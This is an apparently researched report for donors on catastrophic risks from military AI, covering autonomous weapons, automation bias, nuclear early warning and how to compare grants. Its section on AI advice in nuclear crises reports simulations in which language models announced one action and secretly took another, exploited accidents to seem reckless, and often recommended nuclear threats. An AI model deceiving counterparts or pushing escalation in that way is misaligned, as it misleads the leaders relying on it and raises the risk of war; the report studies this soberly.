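# Philanthropic funding to reduce catastrophic risks from military AI

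## Military AI and the donor's choice

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from weapons to planning, intelligence and early warning. Much of it is mundane, such as the logistics, communications and training uses that Maas (2023) mentions alongside cyberwarfare. The Belfer Center at Harvard cites estimates that armed forces worldwide spent $9.2 billion on AI in 2023, twice as much as in 2022, and may spend $38.8 billion in 2028.

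A small number of private donors worry that military AI will make a war between major powers, or the use of nuclear weapons, more likely. Such a war could be a global catastrophe, with many millions of deaths. Donors can pay for research, meetings between experts from rival states, a treaty campaign and a few other things, but these affect militaries only indirectly, through several intermediaries. Choosing among these options is hard, partly because "military AI" covers systems that have little in common.

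### What the term covers

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition closely follows a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* identifies as the origin of the most common definition. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. The definition does not mention AI, and some autonomous weapons use none. Not every drone is an autonomous weapon, since a pilot on the ground may choose each target. Some loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target appears, can attack on their own and others cannot, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An older example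 of an autonomous weapon is the Phalanx, a gun that US warships carry to defend against incoming missiles.

A decision-support system gives commanders information, forecasts or recommended actions but does not itself use force. For example, the Israeli military's targeting software in Gaza, which the press calls the Gospel, proposes targets, and officers decide whether to strike. Similar software could also inform the decision to go to war at all. Researchers at the Australian National University study this possibility, and one of their concerns is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person who approves every recommendation in a few seconds is formally in charge but may contribute very little to the decision.

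Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and carry orders on nuclear weapons. The best-known case of automation in NC3 predates modern AI. By most accounts, the Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", into service in the mid-1980s. If officials activated it in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker. AI can also affect nuclear risk without being involved in launch orders, for instance by sorting early-warning data or by helping one side find the other's missile submarines. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Maas and his co-authors, therefore considers AI "in", "around" and "against" nuclear forces.

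These distinctions are useful to a donor because even a perfect treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the Gospel or an early-warning algorithm. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise says that no outcome of the UN talks on autonomous weapons can address the full range of risks from military AI.

### Automated or autonomous?

Engineers often call a machine "automated" if it follows fixed rules in a predictable setting, and "autonomous" if it can handle a less predictable one. There is no agreed boundary between the two, which makes weapons like the Phalanx hard to classify.

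The Navy first installed the Phalanx gun in 1980, aboard the USS Coral Sea. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at threats that have got past a fleet's other defences. At that stage a missile is seconds from impact, and NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, says that the designers automated such guns because people cannot react in time. The US Navy's fact file *MK 15* says that the Phalanx "automatically" detects, evaluates, tracks and engages threats, and a few lines later that it performs nearly the same functions "autonomously".

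Read literally, the 2012 definition covers the Phalanx. Yet a briefing for the US Congress, quoted in The Convergence's *Do Androids Dream of Electric War*, states that the United States "is not known to currently have" lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. A United Nations report that called for a moratorium on such weapons singled out the gun for more scrutiny, according to Defense Daily's *Navy's Phalanx Cited In U.N. Report Critical Of Autonomous Targeting*. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons does not cover systems that only defend against other weapons. That exemption suits a gun that shoots at missiles, but it suits the current Phalanx less well because the Navy has upgraded it to engage helicopters and small boats, which usually have people in them.

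Forecasters run into the same difficulty. In October 2025, 17 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of April 2031 for a G20 country to field fully autonomous lethal weapons with no human in the loop, although on a literal reading of the Pentagon's wording this had already happened in 1980.

Software makes the boundary even harder to police. A remotely piloted boat and an autonomous one can have the same hull, sensors and gun, and an inspector at a distance cannot tell which program is running. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* cites this as a reason for rules covering all uncrewed systems. It adds that many remotely piloted craft will probably carry autonomous functions that switch on when an enemy jams their communications. The effect of a grant for a rule about "autonomous weapons" therefore depends heavily on who writes the definition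 and whether anyone can check compliance.

### Civilian deaths and great-power war

The best-known objection to autonomous weapons is that they might kill people unlawfully or by mistake. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that machines would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they miss subtle human cues, and that they would also do badly in settings such as protests. Another objection is moral and does not depend on error rates. In a 2026 appeal, UN Secretary-General Guterres and Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line". Both objections concern humanitarian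 harm.

Strategic risk is the risk that military AI makes war between major powers, or nuclear use, more likely or worse. It could arise even between two rival navies whose autonomous fleets obey the laws of war perfectly and have never harmed a civilian. In a crowded strait, one fleet could mistake a manoeuvre for an attack and fire, the other could fire back, and both governments could learn of the battle only after it had ended. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent through error, accident or misreading rather than by decision. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) counts AI in military decision-making among global catastrophic risks largely because of speed, since humans may start such a spiral and then be unable to control it. The likelihood of this is disputed, and most of the evidence comes from war games, historical near misses and argument.

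In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues for putting strategic risk first. He accepts that machines might save lives by replacing soldiers, but contends that even a modest increase in the chance of a major or nuclear war would far outweigh that benefit. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a nuclear war would kill 500 million people and that a programme of grants lowers its probability by one in 100,000. The programme would save 5,000 lives in expectation, enough to compete with much humanitarian work.

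The whole calculation depends on the figure of one in 100,000, which nobody knows how to measure. It could be ten times too high, or the true effect could be zero. A donor who distrusts such figures, or who thinks people dying in present wars should come first, can reasonably choose humanitarian work instead. Some measures could serve both aims. A rule that gives officers enough time to reject a machine's recommendation might protect civilians in one war and prevent escalation in another. More accurate targeting, however, spares bystanders without slowing down a crisis, and leaders who expect few civilian deaths might become readier to use force.

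### The Founders Pledge report

*Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022) appears to be the first full donor's guide to the question. Christian Ruhl published it in May 2022 at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity. He had joined in November 2021 from Perry World House, a global affairs think tank at the University of Pennsylvania. Founders Pledge sets out the four steps of his argument in a public summary, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*.

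Ruhl argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the strategic risks of military AI, and that donors have given too little money to study them. He is concerned with four risks: faster decisions, automation bias, systems so complex that accidents and escalation become more likely, and military competition that leads states to neglect the safety of more advanced AI. He treats autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" for existing dangers such as nuclear war. Three years later, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), by Kanaka Rajan and colleagues, still called the effects of AI on military decision-making understudied. This supports Ruhl only weakly, because researchers often introduce a paper by calling its subject understudied.

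According to Ruhl, the largest organisations in the field concentrate on humanitarian issues, and the few people who study anything beyond "slaughterbots" (small drones that hunt and kill people on their own) get even less funding. He sees a shortage of talent and room for more money. A diagram in the summary uses colour to distinguish "flashy" problems from "boring" but neglected ones.

The third step in Ruhl's argument is that a formal treaty or "killer robot ban", the remedy most campaigners want, is not the most tractable solution. He means that the same extra effort would achieve more elsewhere, not that a ban is impossible or undesirable. Later evidence tends to support him. In October 2025, Metaculus users put the chance that the United States would sign a ban treaty before 2031 at 5%. In November 2026, Anews reported, the states in the UN talks gave themselves two more years without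 settling whether any new rules would be binding.

Ruhl therefore advises donors to concentrate on strategic risks, including effects on nuclear stability, and on the states most likely to build and use these systems, even if that means leaving out other countries. He also advises them to fund research and confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are usually voluntary steps between rivals, such as a hotline or a notification rule, that make accidents and misreadings less likely. Founders Pledge maintains that CBMs have a track record with militarily useful technologies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already explored the idea in a report, CNAS (2021), reasoning that all countries share an interest in preventing inadvertent war, but it warned that such measures were no panacea.

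The fourth step does not follow from the third. Showing that a ban is hard to get does not show that CBMs are easier to get, or that anyone would comply with them in a crisis. The summary also lists the ban's poor prospects as a reason why the problem is neglected, which is odd. If the ban does have poor prospects, that would suggest existing money is badly spent, not that there is too little of it. Supporting the recommendation therefore requires evidence about research and CBMs themselves, not just about the weaknesses of the treaty campaign.

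Founders Pledge acted on the advice. In October 2022 it launched a fund for global catastrophic risks, whose scope includes great-power war, NC3 and autonomous weapons, according to *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022). In 2023 the fund gave $100,000 to the Center for a New American Security to explore an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", an idea from Ruhl's full report (pages 32 to 41). On its advice, a German fund, Zukunft Bewahren, gave another $100,000 for a workshop to test the proposals.

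### How the report looked four years later

In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), Matt Lerner, who leads research there, says he thinks events have borne out the organisation's concern. He cites the US military's new Autonomous Warfare Command, which was reported that April. The specific forecasts cited in the 2022 report have a more mixed record.

One was a Metaculus question on whether an autonomous assassination would happen by 2025, which resolved "no" in January 2025. Lerner calls this a close one, citing drone warfare in Ukraine and early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces before firing. It may have been close, but he does not give the probability that forecasters had assigned, and without it the outcome is little evidence of how good their judgement was.

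The report had also repeated an estimate by Aguirre that AI could push the cost of killing a person in war below $400. Lerner puts the figure for Ukraine's drones at about $1,000 per Russian soldier killed and describes them as "almost there". But $1,000 is two and a half times $400, and his figure does not separate autonomous drones from those a human pilot steers to the target.

Lerner is less precise about the predictions that bear on strategic risk. The 2022 report predicted a "race to the bottom" on safety and dangerously fast battlefield decisions, and he suggests that the second prediction may already have come true in US operations against Iran. He also cites Gaza, where he says AI let the Israeli military identify and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before. More hopefully, Presidents Biden and Xi publicly committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and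 the US position became law a few weeks later. Founders Pledge had funded US–China dialogues on AI before the presidents made this commitment, but it is hard to establish that the dialogues led to it.

Nearly all the forecasts with numbers attached are about killing by drones, including the new one that Lerner adds, a 75% chance on Metaculus that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Ruhl's central claim was that escalation between major powers is the larger danger, and the use of cheap drones in Ukraine neither confirms nor refutes it. The retrospective gives good reason to believe that military AI has arrived roughly on schedule, but much less reason to believe that donors who followed the report's advice got more for their money than they would have from a treaty campaign.

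### Six ways to spend the money

Ruhl's advice favours research and CBMs, with direct talks between the main powers as a possible starting point. A donor who wants to test that advice has six options to compare:

- Research on strategic risk pays academics and think tanks to work out how military AI could start or widen a war, sometimes simply by buying professors out of their teaching.
- Work on confidence-building measures turns general ideas, such as a hotline or a rule on how armed drones should behave near a rival's ships, into texts that governments could adopt.
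- Track II dialogue brings experts and former officials of rival states together for unofficial talks, in the hope that what they learn reaches the people in office.
- Treaty campaigns press governments for binding limits on autonomous weapons, so far mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states decide by consensus.
- Training programmes prepare specialists who understand both AI and military affairs, and help them into jobs in government, the armed forces and research.
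- Work on national rules aims to change how a single country legislates for, buys and tests its own military AI, without waiting for its rivals to agree.

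## How military AI could lead to a catastrophic war

Swarms of armed drones are probably not how military AI would kill millions of people, though they get much of the public attention. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke see considerably more danger in AI's effects on nuclear weapons. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions of the world, and they think swarms are unlikely to cause one soon because production limits and costs still make them a poor substitute for existing weapons of mass destruction.

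Donors are therefore worried about a large war, fought mainly with existing weapons, that would have stayed small or never started without AI. Any account of how this might happen has to explain how a technical feature of military AI could cause a first clash, and how that clash could grow into a major war. The second step is harder to establish. As a made-up example, if military AI caused one extra serious clash between major powers every ten years, and one in 200 such clashes grew into a major war, the yearly risk of a major war would rise by 0.05 percentage points. Nobody has a good estimate of either number, and nearly all the experiments concern only the first.

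### Decisions too fast to check

Software can shorten the time between noticing a target and firing at it. A commander who takes ten minutes to check a report is at a disadvantage against a rival who needs two, so commanders may give officers or machines advance permission to fire under certain conditions. An error that somebody would have noticed within the hour can then lead to an attack. If the other side has made similar arrangements, the fighting can escalate before either government can stop it.

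The first step, using AI to speed up military targeting, has already happened. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a US Army corps that cut its targeting time by a factor of 100 with the Maven Smart System, software that combines data and helps to identify targets. Twenty people performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during Operation Iraqi Freedom. President Kennedy's advisers worked much more slowly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the recordings of their meetings run to 43 hours.

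It is less clear that the later steps follow. A government could let a corps find targets in minutes while its president still takes longer to decide on war. The pathway is most plausible where waiting is dangerous, for instance if naval commanders expect to lose their ships before they can fire, or where local commanders have standing permission to shoot back.

### Automation bias

People may not check a system's output even when they have enough time. An officer whose system is nearly always right may gradually stop verifying its recommendations and then accept one that is badly wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. Better software could therefore be less safe than its designers expect. Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases and its operator catches 80% of the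 errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 2% of cases. If engineers cut the error rate to 3% but the operator then catches only 20% of the errors, uncaught errors rise to 2.4% of cases.

In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification functions of the US Patriot air-defence missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, and say that an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings made these failures more likely.

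The newest experiment compares future officers with civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadets then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, that was said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The civilians were 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

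In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice alone, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the amount of testing made little difference to civilians.

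The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That figure looks inflated. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, which makes about 524 trials. The study counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and keeping that answer is not rejecting advice.

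In the earlier, much larger experiment, Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% in the middle of the range, and 16% among those with the most. The measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was good or bad, which weakens the usual interpretation that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds with no time limit, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and those who were guessing had good reason to take advice.

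It is uncertain how far these results apply to real commanders. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. They worked alone, without a superior demanding more targets. The study also could not detect errors of omission, where an operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The cadets' results are still encouraging because they suggest military training may reduce the problem, but the study did not test whether training was the cause.

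### Accidents between interacting systems

Two military AI systems can each work as intended and still cause a disaster when they interact. One side's patrol software might classify a fast approach as hostile and move to block it, while the other side's software classifies blocking as preparation for an attack. A common analogy is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sharp fall and recovery in US share prices within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

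Neither side can test its software against its rival's real software, so each has to guess how the other will behave. Modern AI is also brittle, meaning its performance can drop quickly in conditions unlike its training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* adds that a system trained for many climates but validated only in Europe may do badly in the tropics, and that its users may not notice. The paper's hypothetical example of escalation is an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. There appears to be no well-documented case of rival autonomous systems provoking each other into battle.

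The consequences of a first shot depend on whether the other government believes it was an accident. Payne simulated this problem with language models playing the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each time a leader chose an action, there was a small chance that the program would replace it with a more violent one and inform only that leader. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the 21 games, and two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from them. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless. But Payne designed the accidents so that they could only escalate the conflict, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often real ones would happen or how people would respond. If this pathway is real, a hotline or an agreed rule for reporting malfunctions would matter most just after the first shot.

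### A lower political cost of starting a fight

Leaders may be more willing to use force when they expect few of their own soldiers to die. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a danger even if autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. A government that loses fewer soldiers faces less opposition at home, so it starts more small conflicts. A weak state attacked in this way is likely to look for other ways to retaliate, including terrorism and assassination. When the two sides are equally powerful, each small conflict could grow into a large one. By this argument, improving the weapons increases the danger.

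This argument rests on reasoning and historical examples, not measurement. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, goes a little further with a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the attacker's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of war and raising the political benefit of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would change the incentives only marginally.

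The dissertation also surveyed Russians and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on their support for a military intervention in one proposed scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. This counts somewhat against the argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which depends on public reactions at home. However, their argument concerns opinion after soldiers have died, which a survey about a proposed intervention can't measure. The survey also covered ordinary Russians, not the people who would order an intervention. RAND published the dissertation in July 2026, but the student submitted it in August 2023.

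Robots may make small clashes more common, but the number of major wars also depends on how likely each clash is to escalate. If uncrewed forces doubled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each one escalates, the risk of major war would stay the same. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concentrate on the number of clashes, while optimists tend to concentrate on the chance of escalation.

### Competition that cuts testing

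Fear of a rival can lead militaries to deploy systems before they are ready. Both sides might prefer that everyone test thoroughly rather than rush, and still rush, because each most fears being stuck in testing while the other deploys. The faults then stay hidden until a crisis exposes them, perhaps by one of the routes above, so this pathway mostly makes the others worse.

There is some evidence that militaries are rushing to adopt AI. In 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme to field thousands of uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. Maas and colleagues report that many armed forces lacked clear ethics or safety standards for procuring AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* suggests that governments which cannot judge the value of AI weapons may overinvest as a precaution, and may even look for conflicts to test them in. However, a short schedule can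 also mean that a system is simple, and none of this evidence establishes that a particular force skipped a test it would otherwise have done, or that an accident followed.

Militaries also have reasons to be cautious. Officers do not want weapons that fail or attack their own side, and Maas and colleagues expect conspicuous early failures to reduce enthusiasm for complex systems such as coordinated swarms. These pressures correct faults that show up in exercises or small wars. They do much less about a fault that appears only when two major powers confront each other, because the first failure could be catastrophic.

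### Early warning and the survival of nuclear forces

With nuclear weapons, a single mistaken decision could be enough to start a catastrophic war. The best-known near miss happened in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false, partly because an attack with so few missiles made no sense to him. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on.

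AI could reduce false alarms by combining data from many sensors. But even if a system is very accurate, most of its alarms will be false, because real attacks are so rare. If the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system never misses one but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, about 99% of its alarms will be false. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack on which to train the software, so they must rely on missile tests and simulations, and brittle software could fail when real events differ from these. The danger depends on how officials respond to an alarm, and is greatest if a long run of good performance has convinced them that the system no longer makes mistakes.

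A second danger, which does not require any error, is that AI may help a state find its rival's nuclear missiles. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, so states hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. AI may help locate them by picking out faint patterns in satellite images or underwater sound. If a state has four submarines at sea and a rival has a 10% chance of locating each one, independently, the rival's chance of locating all four is one in 10,000. If the chance for each rises to 70%, the chance of locating all four rises to about one in four. Real detections would not be independent, since a method that finds one submarine will probably find the others too, and this would push the one-in-four chance higher.

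A government that fears losing its forces can respond in several ways, most of them dangerous. It can plan to launch on the first warning, before it knows whether the attack is real. It can move its weapons out of their bases early in a crisis, which looks like preparation for war. It may also be tempted to delegate or automate the decision to retaliate. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed to gain credibility because people had less control.

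This pathway to war requires only that a government believe its forces are vulnerable. False rumours about a rival's algorithm could have the same effect as a true report, and a government that knows its rival cannot find its submarines has good reason not to reveal how it knows. For now, the case for this pathway rests on deterrence theory, because the real capabilities are secret and no public experiment has tested how leaders would react to their forces becoming vulnerable.

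### AI advice to leaders in a nuclear crisis

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. Under such a promise, an official can still ask a language model to summarise a crisis or draft a list of options. If the model regularly includes a nuclear threat, the leader who reads the list may come to see such threats as ordinary.

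Jensen and colleagues, who work at a Washington think tank and at the company Scale AI, tested eight language models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. Scale AI has developed its own military language model, so it has an interest in the subject. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model had to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The team varied which country received the advice, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked each model every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers across the whole test.

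Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the escalation answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these recommended threats, and recommendations of actual use stayed below 2% for every model. The average share of nuclear recommendations was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, which may partly reflect those states' real doctrines. Telling the model that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option had a smaller effect, of at most 8 percentage points.

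The inconsistency may be more worrying than the averages. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked a model only once would not see this inconsistency.

No human experts answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether 23% is high. The fixed list of answers also left out much of what a sensible adviser might propose, such as consulting allies, offering a conditional deal or asking for more information. When the team reran a small sample with "none of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers.

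Payne's simulation, published in February 2026, produced far more alarming results. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by deliberate choice and twice through the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

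Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it escalated far more and won 75%. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Buyers of such systems therefore can't assume that a model that shows restraint in one kind of test will show it in another.

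Nuclear use is below 2% in one study and 95% in the other, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. The gap is partly because Jensen and colleagues count answers while Payne counts games, and a typical game involved about 31 choices. If a model used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of independent choices, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, it would have a 45% chance of using them at least once per game. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models were playing to win, with assigned personalities and sometimes a warning that the opportunity might not return, whereas the other study asked for a single recommendation. Neither figure is a forecast of what a model would do in a real crisis, and Payne himself calls his scenarios deliberately artificial.

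The main comparison with people is an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which 214 national security experts played a fictional US-China crisis in teams and language models simulated the responses of similar teams. The experts and the models agreed considerably at a high level but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. Payne says the study found the models significantly more aggressive than the humans, a stronger claim than the paper's abstract makes. The models also failed to represent different kinds of people, since describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the result.

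Experts in a game are closer to real commanders than students or language models are, but they know that their decisions have no real consequences. This pathway depends on leaders following a model's advice, and none of these three studies tested whether a leader with other advisers, a political career and a fear of nuclear war would do so. An experiment that gave human teams good or bad AI advice during a simulated crisis would test this more directly than another tournament between models.

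### What the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran show

Recent wars have shown that armed forces use AI in combat. It is much less clear how much they let the software decide, partly because the best-informed people are officers and manufacturers with reasons to exaggerate or keep silent.

Ukraine's defence ministry says it has deployed Delta, a system that combines battlefield data, at all levels of its forces. Kahn and colleagues list it with two similar Ukrainian systems that also produce recommendations. Weapons are harder to assess. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander of Ukraine's armed forces, has said that the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, uses an American-designed Nvidia computing module to track targets autonomously. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what such weapons can do and whether their autonomous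 modes have been used in combat without human oversight. A 2025 survey of Russian and Ukrainian drones by the Institute for the Study of War, cited by Kahn and colleagues, is titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports claimed that officers had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think this claim is probably wrong and attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If they are right, the problem was more that commanders knowingly set a permissive rule than that operators trusted a machine too much, so training operators to resist automation bias would do little to fix it.

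The main claims about Maven's role in the war against Iran come from a March 2026 Bloomberg report. It said US Central Command relied on the software to bring senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call Maven a key part of how the United States struck thousands of targets in a short time. The claim that Maven was used heavily seems well supported, but it is difficult for outsiders to check how much it contributed to the strikes or how often it made errors.

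These three wars are evidence that AI speeds up targeting, but not that it started any of them or drew in another major power. They also do not test what happens when two equally fast opponents react to each other, because Israel and the United States had large technological advantages over their enemies, and Ukraine's fastest systems still seem to leave much of the work to people.

### How AI could make war less likely

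Some of the same features could prevent wars. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. More trust in the machine would have saved lives and avoided a dangerous incident between two hostile states. Better information could also reassure a government that a rival's military exercise is not preparation for an attack.

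Removing soldiers can also make it easier to back down. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a pilot had died, Trump would have been under much more pressure to respond. This is only one case, and it could equally be evidence that drones encourage risky missions near an enemy's coast.

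Faster analysis might also give leaders more time. If staff can assemble a picture in ten minutes that used to take six hours, the president could spend the remaining hours thinking. The benefit disappears if either side uses the time to strike first. Finally, robots may strengthen the defender. The RAND dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of success and lower the cost of mobilising, which would make its promises to defend others more credible.

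These points make it quite possible that AI will improve the handling of ordinary crises. A donor concerned with catastrophe would still have reason to worry, because software that prevents several small clashes but fails in an unfamiliar confrontation between nuclear powers could reduce the number of wars and still increase the expected number of deaths. The case for optimism is strongest for tools that help people check information, and weakest for tools that act before anyone can check it.

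### How much is evidence and how much is argument

Automation bias has the best experimental support, although the experiments tested aircraft identification and the rates among cadets were low. Faster targeting has the best support from actual wars. There is good evidence that language models are inconsistent and sometimes recommend nuclear threats, but almost none about how their advice would influence leaders. The evidence that competition reduces testing is circumstantial. A formal model supports the claim that robots make leaders more willing to fight, but a survey found no effect on public support. Concerns about accidents between rival systems and threats to the survival of nuclear forces rest mainly on argument, as does much of the concern about AI in early warning, even though these are among the most direct routes to a catastrophe.

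Ranking the dangers by the quality of the evidence would be a mistake, because some are easier to test than others. Researchers can recruit cadets to identify aircraft, but they cannot stage a confrontation between two navies to see what happens when their software malfunctions. The untested pathways may be the more serious ones, or they may sound convincing only because nobody can refute them. Donors therefore take a risk if they fund a remedy that works only if one particular pathway is real. Measures that give people time to check information and a way to explain an accident would help with several pathways.

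## How to compare one grant with another

Nobody can count the wars that a grant has prevented. If a hotline helps two governments settle an incident at sea, outsiders will see only that the incident ended, and it might have ended anyway. Donors therefore have to estimate the effects of grants in advance, and two methods are common. One is to compare whole fields, such as military AI and nuclear security, and estimate where extra money would do the most good. The other is to estimate the probability of each step between a single grant and the deaths it might avert.

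### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The usual way to compare fields comes from Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later turned it into a formula, which it explains in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The aim is to find how much good an extra dollar does. That is hard to guess directly, so the formula splits it into three ratios:

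- Scale is the good done for each percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in the resources that go into it.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar buys. A gift of $10,000 adds 1% to a budget of $1 million, but only 0.01% to a budget of $100 million.

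Multiplying the three gives good done per extra dollar, because the terms in the middle cancel:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose that solving 1% of a problem saves 1,000 lives, that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.01% of the problem, and that a $10,000 grant provides that increase. The grant then saves ten lives, at $1,000 each.

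The equation is true by definition, so any mistake must lie in the estimates that go into it. Oesterheld (2017) points out in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that the strict definitions also stop the three factors from being rules of thumb, and that people probably do not apply them so strictly. In the formula, funding a field with a tiny budget has no value if the problem is trivial or money cannot help, yet in conversation donors often call a field "neglected" as if that alone were a reason to fund it.

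Because fields differ so much, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much. A field with $10 million in annual spending scores 8 for neglectedness, and one with $1 million scores 10. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score because it requires a prediction, while scale and neglectedness can mostly be measured. For catastrophic risks, scale also requires a prediction.

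### Why a small budget might matter

A field's existing budget matters to a donor only if returns diminish, meaning that the ten-millionth dollar does less good than the first. The standard assumption is that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million would then achieve about as much as going from $10 million to $20 million.

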